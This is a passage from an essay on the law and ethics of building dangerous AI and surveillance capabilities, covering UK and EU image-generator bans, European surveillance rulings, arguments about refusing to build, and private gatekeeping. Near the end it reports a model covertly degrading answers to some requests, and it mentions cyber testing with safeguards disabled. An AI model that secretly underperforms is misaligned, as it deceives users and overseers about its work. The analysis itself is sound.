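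The Act does not explain why the two offences differ, but the wording of the adult defence suggests a reason. An adult can consent to an intimate image, so a maker can try to separate permitted uses from wrongful ones, and Parliament can reasonably ask whether the maker tried hard enough. A child cannot give consent that would make an abuse image acceptable, so a maker who took every reasonable step to prevent wrongful use would have to prevent all use. Parliament has in effect found that the value premise fails for this tool, and the defence in section 66I would serve no purpose.

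Consent cannot be the whole explanation, because section 46A also covers images of children who don't exist. The government says it bans these images because they normalise abuse, because offenders use them to groom and blackmail children, and because they make it harder for investigators to identify real victims. Someone who doubts those effects could consistently accept the ban for images of real children and question it for wholly invented ones. A critic could answer that investigators often cannot tell the two apart, so an exception for invented children would protect offenders who used real children's photographs.

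Both offences exempt people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, members of the British intelligence services, and Ofcom. The exemptions cover uses other than the forbidden tool's intended purpose, so they are not examples of access controls justifying the tool. A police analyst who runs a seized model to find out whose photographs went into it is studying the tool. An officer who used it for its intended purpose would have no defence. Even members of the intelligence services must prove that they were carrying out one of their service's functions.

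Section 46A also has defences for people who come across a generator innocently. Someone who received it unasked and did not keep it for long is not guilty of possessing it. Someone accused of possessing or supplying a generator can plead that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. Someone accused of making one cannot plead ignorance, presumably because anyone who adapts a model for a particular use knows what that use is.

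The tool that lawmakers treated more severely is the one that is still legal to make. Under the commencement rules in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, section 46A takes effect only when a minister makes regulations, and it was still not in force in late August 2026. Making, possessing or sharing the images themselves was already a crime.

### Letting people test what a model can do

Such a ban can obstruct people trying to make models safer. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law barred companies from testing whether their models could produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or put them at serious legal risk if they tried. As a result, they could not find out whether their safeguards worked.

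Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* let ministers create a defence for testers they authorise. Ministers may attach conditions, charge fees and make it a crime to break those conditions. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the aim was to "ensure AI systems can be made safe at the source", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Ministers have had this power since 29 June, but testers have no defence under it until ministers use it.

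This is a defensible access control for a forbidden capability. A tester makes the image only to learn whether others could, just as the drug-discovery team generated toxic molecules to warn its colleagues. The necessity premise supports the control because a developer who cannot try to produce the forbidden output has no direct way to confirm that a model will refuse.

The list of offences that the testing defence may cover includes section 46A but not section 66I. The omission matters less for testers who only possess or run a generator of adult images, because section 66I bans neither act and the list includes the offence of creating such an image. Somebody who adapts a model to probe it, or supplies one to a tester, is less clearly protected, though they might argue that they were acting to prevent crime. Ministers can add offences to the list.

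The most developed criticism in the Lords was that the law on child abuse images reaches too few people. According to the government's factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" who have not optimised a model for abuse. On 2 March 2026 Lord Davies of Gower, a Conservative, told the Lords that the Grok scandal had shown how people could misuse mainstream tools (Parallel Parliament, *Report (2nd Day)*, 2026). Baroness Kidron's amendment, printed in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, would have required providers of online services, including language models, to assess how likely people were to use their services to create such images. Providers regulated under the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days and agree on steps to reduce it.

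In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she argued that a risk can still be reduced, whereas a harm is "something already done". The sections on generators that Parliament passed contain no such duty. The Act also lets ministers permit testing, but it doesn't oblige any company to test. A developer that never looks for the problem is therefore in no worse position under section 46A than one that does.

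### The European Union's two tests

The EU's new ban covers that developer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a ban on systems that make these images to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include it. The Council, where national governments negotiate, and the European Parliament both included a ban in their negotiating positions in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The two agreed on the law on 7 May, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026).

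The ban covers child sexual abuse material, and realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider, meaning a company that puts a system on the market or into service, can break the ban in two ways.

Under what might be called the *intended-purpose test*, a provider breaks the law if its system is intended to generate such material, however good its safeguards are. For example, an app sold for making fake nude images of strangers is illegal even if it verifies every customer's passport.

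The *missing-safeguards test* applies to systems with other purposes. The provider breaks the law if the forbidden output is both a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes, and one that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent reliably and to correct when people observe or report misuse. A general image editor that undresses people whenever a user asks fails this test. One that did so once through a one-off error would probably pass, since nobody could reproduce the result. If someone else downloads a model and retrains it extensively to make such images, the original provider is probably not liable either.

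The regulation's preamble, which guides courts but does not impose duties, lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting how people use it and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and can be shown to prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Restrictions on users can therefore help, but a subscription requirement like X's would not be enough by itself if subscribers could still get the images.

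The EU's missing-safeguards test covers child abuse material as well as intimate images of adults, so safeguards can sometimes excuse a provider even if its system could produce child abuse material. This is consistent with the British approach. A general image model has many good uses, and its safeguards are meant to block an indefensible one. British law reaches a similar result by leaving developers of such models out of section 46A entirely. The EU rule is stricter because it excuses developers only if they maintain adequate safeguards.

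Consent complicates the intended-purpose test for images of adults. According to the preamble, a system intended to generate intimate material should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A provider whose tool is for consenting performers seems to need such a check to show that its purpose is lawful. On that reading, the check helps show what the system is for, but could not justify a system intended to work without consent. The wording leaves some doubt about what happens if a provider checks consent in good faith but does it badly.

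The AI Act's ban applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, and according to its preamble it should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. A company could therefore build an undressing model and keep it in the laboratory without breaking the EU ban, whereas section 66I covers making the tool as well as supplying it. The EU ban also leaves out realistic images that don't reveal intimate parts, such as those produced by "Put her in a bikini", one of the typical requests during the Grok episode.

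Providers that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. The preamble answers the objection that the ban interferes with free expression and the freedom to run a business by explaining that the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows consensual images, and asks providers of general systems only for reasonable measures. This answer is persuasive for large companies that host their own models, but less so for volunteers who publish downloadable models, although the preamble says that corrective measures should take account of how a system was released.

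### Face databases and live face recognition

The AI Act already contained a ban that resembles the British rule on child abuse image generators. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras. Clearview AI built its service this way. The ban has no exception for police forces, serious crimes or court orders, so a seller cannot defend itself by showing that it vets its customers.

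The ban covers only "untargeted" collection, and the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act accept that collecting pictures of one particular suspect is targeted and therefore outside the ban. Lawmakers objected to gathering the faces of people who were not suspected of anything, as the Dutch regulator had in Clearview's case. The ban applies to systems that create or expand a database, so it is unclear how far it covers someone who only searches an existing one. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so an intelligence agency may fall outside the ban.

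Live face recognition is treated differently. Police may use it to identify people at a distance in public places only when this is strictly necessary to search for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the results. Each country must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions.

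These conditions restrict each use as well as the user, a kind of access control that spyware sellers lacked. They apply only to use, so a company may build and sell a live system that police can rarely switch on. Campaigners such as European Digital Rights wanted a complete ban, arguing that cameras installed for the exceptions will be available for everything else, while several governments wanted wider exceptions. The campaigners have a point, because the safeguards depend on officers asking permission each time. But the law reflects the fact that police have a much stronger case for finding an abducted child than anyone has for undressing a stranger.

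| Rule | What it bans | Whether safeguards excuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 66I (England and Wales) | Making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images | Yes, if the maker proves it took all reasonable steps against use without consent |
| Section 46A (England and Wales, not in force in late August 2026) | Making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | No |
| EU intended-purpose test | Releasing a system meant to make either kind of forbidden image | No |
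| EU missing-safeguards test | Releasing a system that foreseeably and repeatably makes them | Yes, if the safeguards are reasonable and adequate |
| EU face-scraping ban | Building face databases by untargeted scraping | No |
| EU limits on live face recognition | Police use in public places | Yes, for listed aims with independent approval |

### When judges accept safeguards for state surveillance

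European judges have ruled on whether safeguards can justify government surveillance. Their rulings do not directly bind private developers, but their reasoning applies when developers make the same argument. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it and it is "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as national security or preventing crime.

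*Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021) is the best authority for the view that safeguards can be part of the justification. Campaign groups and journalists challenged Britain's programme for intercepting international communications in bulk. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that states may choose to run such a programme to protect national security. But the programme must have "end-to-end safeguards", because the intrusion grows as officials move from collecting messages to searching them, reading them and keeping the results. An independent body must authorise the interception at the outset, officials must assess whether each stage is necessary and proportionate, and independent supervisors must be able to review the whole operation.

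The British programme failed because a government minister, rather than an independent body, had approved the warrants. The warrant applications also did not describe the categories of search terms analysts would use, and analysts could use terms linked to a named individual without prior internal approval. A government could repair these defects in the controls. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque objected to bulk interception itself, so a better warrant procedure would not have answered his objection. He warned that by accepting bulk interception, the majority had opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe.

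In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the same court refused to let restrictions on use excuse the collection. The police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of two people they had arrested, an 11-year-old boy who was acquitted and a man whose case was dropped. The law let them keep such records indefinitely. The government argued that this had no real effect on either person unless a later search matched them to a crime. The judges answered that storing the data itself interfered with private life, however it was later used. They accepted that the enlarged database had helped solve crimes, but ruled unanimously that its "blanket and indiscriminate" coverage of unconvicted people was disproportionate.

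This ruling recognises something close to an existence objection, since the wrong did not depend on an officer ever searching the record. The judges considered age, the seriousness of the suspected offence, time limits and independent review, all of which could have made a narrower DNA database lawful. These factors limit who goes into the database, and restricting which officers may open it would not have met the court's objection.

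In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The judges objected that it covered practically the whole European population, including people with no link to serious crime, and that it set no adequate rules on access, security or the length of storage. Because they objected to both the directive's scope and its safeguards, a government could still hope that strict access rules would save a new version.

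The court removed most of that hope in later cases. *SpaceNet* (2022) concerned a German law that kept most records for only ten weeks, and location data for four, with strict rules on security and official access. The judges held that access rules, even if followed perfectly, cannot cure the interference caused by keeping everyone's data, because keeping data and consulting it are separate intrusions that each need their own justification. The ruling counts directly against the argument for building a capability under access control.

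The same court does allow general retention for a limited period, subject to independent review, when a country faces a serious and genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. Safeguards therefore help only if the reason for collecting is strong enough. This brings the court's position closer to *Big Brother Watch*, where the interception programme also served national security, but the two courts differ in how readily they accept that a standing programme meets this condition.

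*Podchasov v Russia* (2024) concerned a control that was formally narrow. Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six people it suspected of terrorism-related activity. Telegram refused, saying it could not comply without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not one of the six, challenged the order and the law behind it, which also required companies to store the content of all users' messages for six months.

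The European Court of Human Rights found that Russian law lacked adequate safeguards against abuse, partly because the security services could reach stored messages directly without showing the company a court order. The judges also accepted that decrypting the six suspects' messages would apparently require a weakness affecting every user, including people who posed no threat. Even if better supervision and a judge's order had limited officers to reading the suspects' messages, everyone's messages would have become easier to steal. The court concluded that the duty to decrypt was disproportionate, and noted that investigators had other methods that did not weaken everyone's protection.

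## Refusing to build, and the reply that someone else will

Most of the capabilities in dispute are legal to make, so a developer who thinks a tool should not exist usually has to decide alone whether to build it. John Forge, a philosopher of science at Sydney University, thinks it is wrong to design any weapon, even for a country that is defending itself. His view is a serious challenge to the idea that controlling who gets a weapon can justify designing it, because he objects to the work even when the customer is ideal.

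### Forge's case against designing weapons

Forge defends his view against the military ethicist Jai Galliott in their *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021). His argument has four premises.

1. *Harm.* It is wrong to provide a means of harming people without good reason to believe that this will prevent at least as much harm.
2. *Design.* A weapon is a means of harm by design. Killing is its primary purpose, and its other uses, such as frightening off an attacker, depend on its ability to kill.
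3. *Spread.* A design lasts, and other people can reproduce it elsewhere for other ends.
4. *Foresight.* The designer cannot know or guess all of those uses, and so cannot have the good reason that the harm premise requires.

The argument does not depend on pacifism. In a 2019 book, Forge says Soviet factories were justified in building T-34 tanks to fight the Germans in the Second World War. But Soviet forces later used tanks of the same design to suppress uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. Vetting the wartime customer would not have prevented this, because the same state was the customer both times.

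The premise that a capability will spread once built is weaker for a hosted AI model than for a tank, because the developer sells use of the model and keeps the design. It can therefore cut off a customer whose conduct changes, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military unit. But this control lasts only while the developer prevents theft and remains trustworthy. A change of ownership could end that trustworthiness, and Paragon had a new owner about five years after its founding.

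The foresight premise is easier to dispute. The harm premise compares totals, but Forge then asks whether the designer can expect *only* justified uses. A rifle that prevented 1,000 deaths in a defensive war and was later used in 300 murders would fail that test, even though it prevented more deaths than it caused. Forge could reply that nobody can estimate such totals for a design that armies may copy for a century. Factories in at least ten countries have made Kalashnikov rifles, and tens of millions exist. That reply is strong for a rifle, but weaker when the threat is close and enormous, because the designer then knows much more about the harm she would prevent.

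In Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, Forge accepts that a weapons designer's work is justified at the time if an aggressor is likely to destroy her family and country. He is troubled, though, that the design persists after the danger has passed. Leo Szilard pressed for research on an atomic bomb from 1935 to 1942. Many of the scientists who then built it feared a German bomb, but the United States used theirs on Japan after Germany had surrendered. Forge endorses refusing all war research, yet he also raises the case of a nuclear scientist in a country that a nuclear-armed state has branded a pariah (Philosophy Now). In *The Morality of weapons research*, he denies that any weapon is inherently defensive but says the duty not to provide the means of harm is not absolute.

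### Deterrence, side effects and lost benefits

Some weapons prevent harm through deterrence, without anyone firing them. Forge accepts that deterrence could justify supplying a weapon, but not designing one, since the design will outlast the stand-off. McMahan's *Deterrence and Deontology* examines the argument that nuclear deterrence is immoral because it involves a conditional intention to use the weapons immorally. If this argument were sound, a country could do wrong just by holding a weapon ready, however carefully it controlled access. McMahan thinks there are strong moral arguments against deterrence, but that this is not one of them.

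A designer might also appeal to double effect, saying that she intended to defend her country and did not intend the later crimes. Forge partly agrees. After the 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union, death squads murdered at least a million people there with a German army carbine of 1898 design that was named after Paul Mauser's company. Forge does not hold Mauser responsible for those murders, but he does hold designers responsible for providing a means of killing, and for particular killings if they had reason to expect their weapon to be used in that conflict. Double effect can therefore excuse a designer for abuses she could not have foreseen, but not for the harm the weapon does when it works as intended.

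Galliott objects that the argument would also rule out designing cars, which kill people too, though nobody thinks designing them is wrong. Forge answers that killing is not the primary purpose of a truck, even if a terrorist uses one to kill. His argument therefore needs a test of purpose before it can apply to any AI system. It clearly covers a model trained to select human targets, but not a general model that learned to hack because it learned to write code.

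The argument's implications for research on threats are also unclear. Someone who makes a vaccine-resistant anthrax strain to improve the vaccine is not designing a weapon, so the design premise seems not to apply. The spread premise still applies, because the recipe would be just as useful to an attacker. This is a reason to ask whether safer research would be enough, which was also the main question about the bird flu experiments, but it does not rule out the work in advance.

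The strongest reply is that refusal deprives people of the capability's benefits. Galliott argues that autonomous weapons could recognise a Red Cross symbol and abort a strike, and that banning them would leave armies without a countermeasure against other autonomous weapons. He thinks people with the skill and resources to prevent harm have a duty to use them, and that withdrawing leaves the job to less reputable manufacturers. Forge replies that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy. That is hard to accept in general, since most people would blame a lifeguard who watched a swimmer drown. A more plausible claim is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent an equal amount. This weaker claim supports refusal when little is lost, as with an app that digitally undresses strangers. Supporters of refusal need a further argument when it would leave hospitals exposed to attacks that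 the tool could have stopped.

### Whether guardrails skip a question

The American law scholars Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue in *Against AI Half Measures* that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether some AI systems should exist at all. They consider four common remedies worthwhile but insufficient on their own: transparency, technical fixes for bias, ethical codes that companies write for themselves, and giving individuals control over their data.

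Access control is not one of the four, although the essay also criticises controls that companies add after deployment. Its argument about bias applies quite directly to access control. A system that works equally well for every community can still help its owner manipulate or dominate people. Similarly, a face database that only vetted officers may search still contains the faces of people who never agreed to be in it.

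Hartzog and colleagues also warn that half measures create an illusion of protection. The Grok paywall did not have that effect, since the British government and the European Commission kept demanding a stronger measure, perhaps because the images were on a public feed. A restriction on spyware or a private database attracts much less scrutiny, so it is more likely to give false reassurance.

The essay also argues that technology is not neutral, because people choose its design, and not inevitable, because people can prohibit or reshape it. The remedies it proposes include duties of loyalty and care towards users, rules about design, and outright bans on the most dangerous designs and deployments.

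Computing researchers had already tried to say when a designer should stop. In 2011 Eric Baumer and Six Silberman suggested asking whether a simpler or non-technical approach would work as well, whether the technology would cause more trouble than the problem it addresses, and whether it solves the real problem or only a version of it that a computer can handle. The first question is close to the necessity premise. In 2020 Solon Barocas and colleagues organised a conference session called "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy", which presented refusing to build as an option to researchers who mostly worked on making systems fairer.

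In its 2019 report, the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, called for a ban on using software meant to read emotions from faces or voices in important decisions about people's lives, partly because the science behind it is so weak. Checking an employer's identity cannot make such a program's guesses about a job applicant more accurate. This objection also challenges the value premise, but for a different reason from the objection to undressing apps, because a reliable emotion reader might have some permissible uses.

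### What makes organisations stop

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) studies why organisations abandon AI systems or decide not to build them. It reviews about 160 academic papers, news reports and other sources, and sorts the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from employees or the public, development problems, organisational dynamics, limited resources, and legal concerns. It then looks for real cases in a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies.

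One study identified 91 abandoned systems. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of those decisions, and limited resources to only four. The study used a database of public controversies, which are often about ethics, so these counts don't show that moral objections are very effective. In 77 of the 91 cases the organisation had already deployed the system, so most of these decisions came after the harm or the complaint.

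In a survey, 28 practitioners described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned but went ahead. Development problems were relevant to 14 of these 17 projects, limited resources to nine, and ethical concerns to three. Most respondents reported no specific process for deciding whether to build something. The sample is small and came through professional networks, so it cannot show how often ethical objections stop a project. But it suggests that many projects end before anyone has to settle the moral question.

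Critics may therefore sometimes do better by raising the costs of a project. Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, was criticised for spreading misinformation, but according to Chappidi and Singh the university's public statement mentioned the cost of maintaining it. A decision based on cost is less stable, though, because costs fall. Several respondents expected their organisations to return to an abandoned project if they had more time or staff. Others said their organisation had stopped building a system but still used one, because getting it from someone else had turned out to be cheaper or easier.

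Abandoned systems also reappear elsewhere. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept operating them in Pittsburgh. This gives some support to the most common reply to refusal, that the system will exist anyway.

### If someone else will take the job

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined that reply in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He considers a scientist who is offered work on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country should not do this research but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that if that is a good excuse, it would also excuse a contract killer or a guard at a gas chamber, since someone can always be found for those jobs.

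Most people reject the excuse in those cases, but it is hard to refute if only results matter. On that view, according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), an action that would make no difference is not wrong. Glover accepts this but argues that refusals usually do make some difference. The scientist could instead do useful research that his replacement might not have chosen. His refusal might influence colleagues, and he could campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Taking a job he despises could also damage his honesty and self-respect.

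These side effects are probably larger for AI researchers than for most employees, because few people have their skills and companies compete to hire them. But Glover admits that they do not always settle the matter. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job.

Glover thinks people are wrong to treat a contribution to a harm as nothing when it is too small for anyone to notice. He imagines 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet they all go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, and he calls this the *principle of divisibility*.

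Whether the principle applies to AI developers depends on whether their products add to one another or replace one another. The chemical weapons laboratory has one vacancy, so taking it keeps another scientist out. Software markets usually have no such limit. Suppose a company is going to sell an undressing service to 10,000 people, and a second developer opens a rival service for 100 vetted customers. If 60 of them would otherwise have used the first service, the other 40 are new, and at 15 units of harm each, as with tool B, they add 600 units. The second developer is then more like a bandit than like the replaceable scientist. It could claim to reduce harm only if it drew customers away from the worse service and made them do less damage.

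The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to judging these cases by results alone. In one well-known example, a chemist called George opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job and make faster progress. MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) describes Williams's view that George's deep moral commitments give him a strong ethical reason to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* connects this view to a recurring theme in his work, that moral theories should not alienate people from the values and projects they care about most.

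On this view, George has a responsibility for his own actions that he does not have for the zealous chemist's. He is complicit in making the weapons if he takes the job, even if he works slowly, but not if he refuses and someone else makes them. Developers who refuse to make a surveillance tool often give a similar answer when critics say that a competitor will make it.

Glover replies that George keeps his hands clean by leaving other people to face the weapons sooner. He also thinks that people who admire a refuser's character too easily conclude that the refusal was right. Glover has a point where the benefit of taking part is large and certain. But people are often too optimistic that taking part will let them slow things down. An employee who works slowly may lose the job, and a company that builds a dangerous product carefully still shows its rivals that the product is possible.

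MacAskill is more sympathetic to taking part. He argues that an altruistic person can do good in a morally controversial job by donating much of the salary, provided that either nobody ends up worse off than if the usual applicant had taken the job, or the harm is an unintended side effect of a much greater good. His main example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less productive than another manager would have, and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews.

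Even so, MacAskill does not extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing or child trafficking. He says the moral reasons against these are stronger and do not depend on the results. The maker of an undressing app cannot rely on MacAskill's side-effect condition, because the maker intends the harm. If the app's use is wrong in itself, selling it is not permissible just because a competitor would also sell one, though the competitor's plans may still affect how much good a refusal does.

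### What a delay is worth

Refusals in AI rarely stop a capability for good, but they may delay it. One measure of the likely delay is how far *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best models that companies keep on their own servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the two on one index of capability. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

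The gap is longer for cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the leading open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for two slightly earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model overall is not necessarily the most dangerous, since Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi's training data.

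These figures measure how quickly others follow once a closed model is available and they can learn from what the leader has done, so they do not directly measure what a refusal would achieve. Open-weight developers might take much longer if every leading company refused, but if only one refused, the delay might be far shorter than three months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's best model was level with Claude Fable 5.1. If one of these companies had declined to build a capability, another would probably have built it soon afterward.

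A few months can matter a great deal in cybersecurity. The simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview broke into in April was small and weakly defended. By 1 December, AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a better-protected network in every completed run, after testers switched off their cyber safeguards. With a lag of six or seven months, criminals who rely on downloadable models would be well behind that level for a time.

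The value of that time depends on what defenders can do with it. Like the earlier estimate for gated cyber tools, the table assumes that defenders fix flaws at a constant average rate.

| Lead before others have the tool | Share fixed if a repair takes 6 months on average | Share fixed if a repair takes 2 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 12% |
| 6.5 months | 66% | 24% |

But defenders can reach these figures only if they have the tool during the lead, which favors gated release over refusal. A company that refuses to build a flaw-finder delays attackers and defenders alike, and the flaws are still there when somebody else builds it. Refusal is much easier to justify for tool B, which has no defenders to help. If its 100 customers would do 1,500 units of harm a year, a three-month delay spares their targets 375 units and a delay of six and a half months spares them about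 810, even if a competitor then launches the same tool.

People also disagree about how bad early release would be. In early October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos for download in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had changed in the month after its release. A wave of serious software flaws then came to light, in what some people called "Black October". In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by his view, but said he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

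Lambert still expected open release to speed up trouble that was coming anyway, and noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could steal files from Firefox users who visited it, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit. On this view, a delay spares people from having to do several months' repairs in a rush. The harm avoided is smaller than the disaster some people predicted, but it could still be large for a hospital that has not yet installed the repairs.

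### Agreeing to stop together

Galliott warned that a ban on AI weapons would have unintended consequences, and Forge answered that if everyone agreed to it there would be no such weapons. Such an agreement would answer the replaceability argument, because nobody else would build the weapons. It is most likely to work when each maker would prefer that nobody build the technology and is building it only for fear of being left behind. Makers who want to build it regardless will stop only if someone enforces the agreement. Biologists took a common position on mirror life before anyone could create it, whereas AI companies are discussing limits on systems they are already competing to build.

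Several calls for collective restraint have come from outside the companies. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples included mass surveillance and social scoring, where the objection is to the use itself, and systems that copy themselves without human control, where the objection is to the danger. The next month the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely.

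On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs want to stop further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's unfair business practices law and quote the companies' own leaders on the threat to humanity. An order against all five would answer the objection that one company's restraint only helps the other four, but it would not bind developers such as Moonshot.

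The companies have also begun to discuss limits among themselves. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If companies can game the limit, they have reason to suspect each other, and the agreement is supposed to remove that suspicion.

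Most of these proposals set limits based on danger, which can miss an objectionable purpose completely. A small, old image model built only to make strangers appear naked in photographs would be far below any limit on general ability. Limits based on danger also leave room for access controls. OpenAI's proposal would let a laboratory continue once its safeguards were good enough, and the Statement on Superintelligence would lift its ban once scientists agreed that development was safe. The protocol on blinding lasers has no such condition, so a manufacturer cannot defend selling a blinding laser to a member state's army by saying that another member state would have sold it instead.

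## Who has the right to decide who gets access

If AI laboratories agreed on limits, a few companies would still be setting them for everyone else. Access controls raise the same problem, because someone has to decide who gets access. The authority premise is that whoever decides has the right to do so, but a developer can choose wisely and still lack that right.

### Justification and legitimacy

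In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the American philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes justifying the state from showing that a particular state is legitimate. Justifying the state means answering the anarchist, who thinks that no state is morally acceptable or worth having, by showing that some realistic kind of state is acceptable and better than having none. Legitimacy is a particular state's right to impose binding duties on particular people, to have them comply, and to use force if they don't. On the view Simmons takes from John Locke, a state gets that right from its dealings with each person, above all from the person's free consent. If a foreign army imposed a fair and efficient government, the government's good qualities would not give it the right to rule.

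Simmons compares the state with a business. A business may do good and delight its clients, but that does not give it a right to have you as a client. He also denies that popularity confers legitimacy. People often come to believe in the rights of whoever holds power over them, and if popularity did confer legitimacy, a state could increase its own by indoctrination.

Many philosophers think Simmons separates justification from legitimacy too sharply. Immanuel Kant argued that people cannot enjoy their rights securely without a state, so everyone has a duty to join one and accept its laws. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate when officials use it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens might be expected to endorse. Simmons answers that what people ought to accept is different from what they have accepted, and that Kant never explains why a duty to live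 under some state becomes a duty to obey the one where a person lives. The dispute matters less for AI developers than for governments. A company's list of approved users fails Simmons's test because most of the people it affects have not agreed to it, and Rawls's view gives it little support because no constitution authorizes the company to decide who gets access.

A developer is not a state, though, and declining to sell software imposes no duty on anyone. A follower of Locke could defend the developer, since a business may generally choose its customers. The authority objection is stronger when made on behalf of people who are not customers. Suppose a developer has one place left in a scheme for finding software flaws, and must choose between a bank with 40 million customers and a company that supplies electricity to 4 million people. Engineers can estimate how many flaws each applicant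 would repair, but they cannot calculate how much a stolen account matters compared with a night without heating. The choice affects everyone who depends on the bank or the electricity company, and none of them asked the developer to make it.

### The complaint against private gatekeepers

After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, Tanya Verma complained that a private firm was acting as manufacturer, regulator and appeals court at once. Normally a regulator can refuse a manufacturer's product, and a court can overrule the regulator. If one firm does all three jobs, an organisation it turns away can appeal only to that firm.

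Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, openly passed requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model, but Anthropic also made it give worse answers to certain other requests without telling anyone. *Leviathan Waking*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes these as requests about building advanced language models. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes the measure as a safeguard against distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible on 11 June, two days after the release. The quick reversal counts in Anthropic's favour, but users obtained it by protesting, and they had no regulator to order it.

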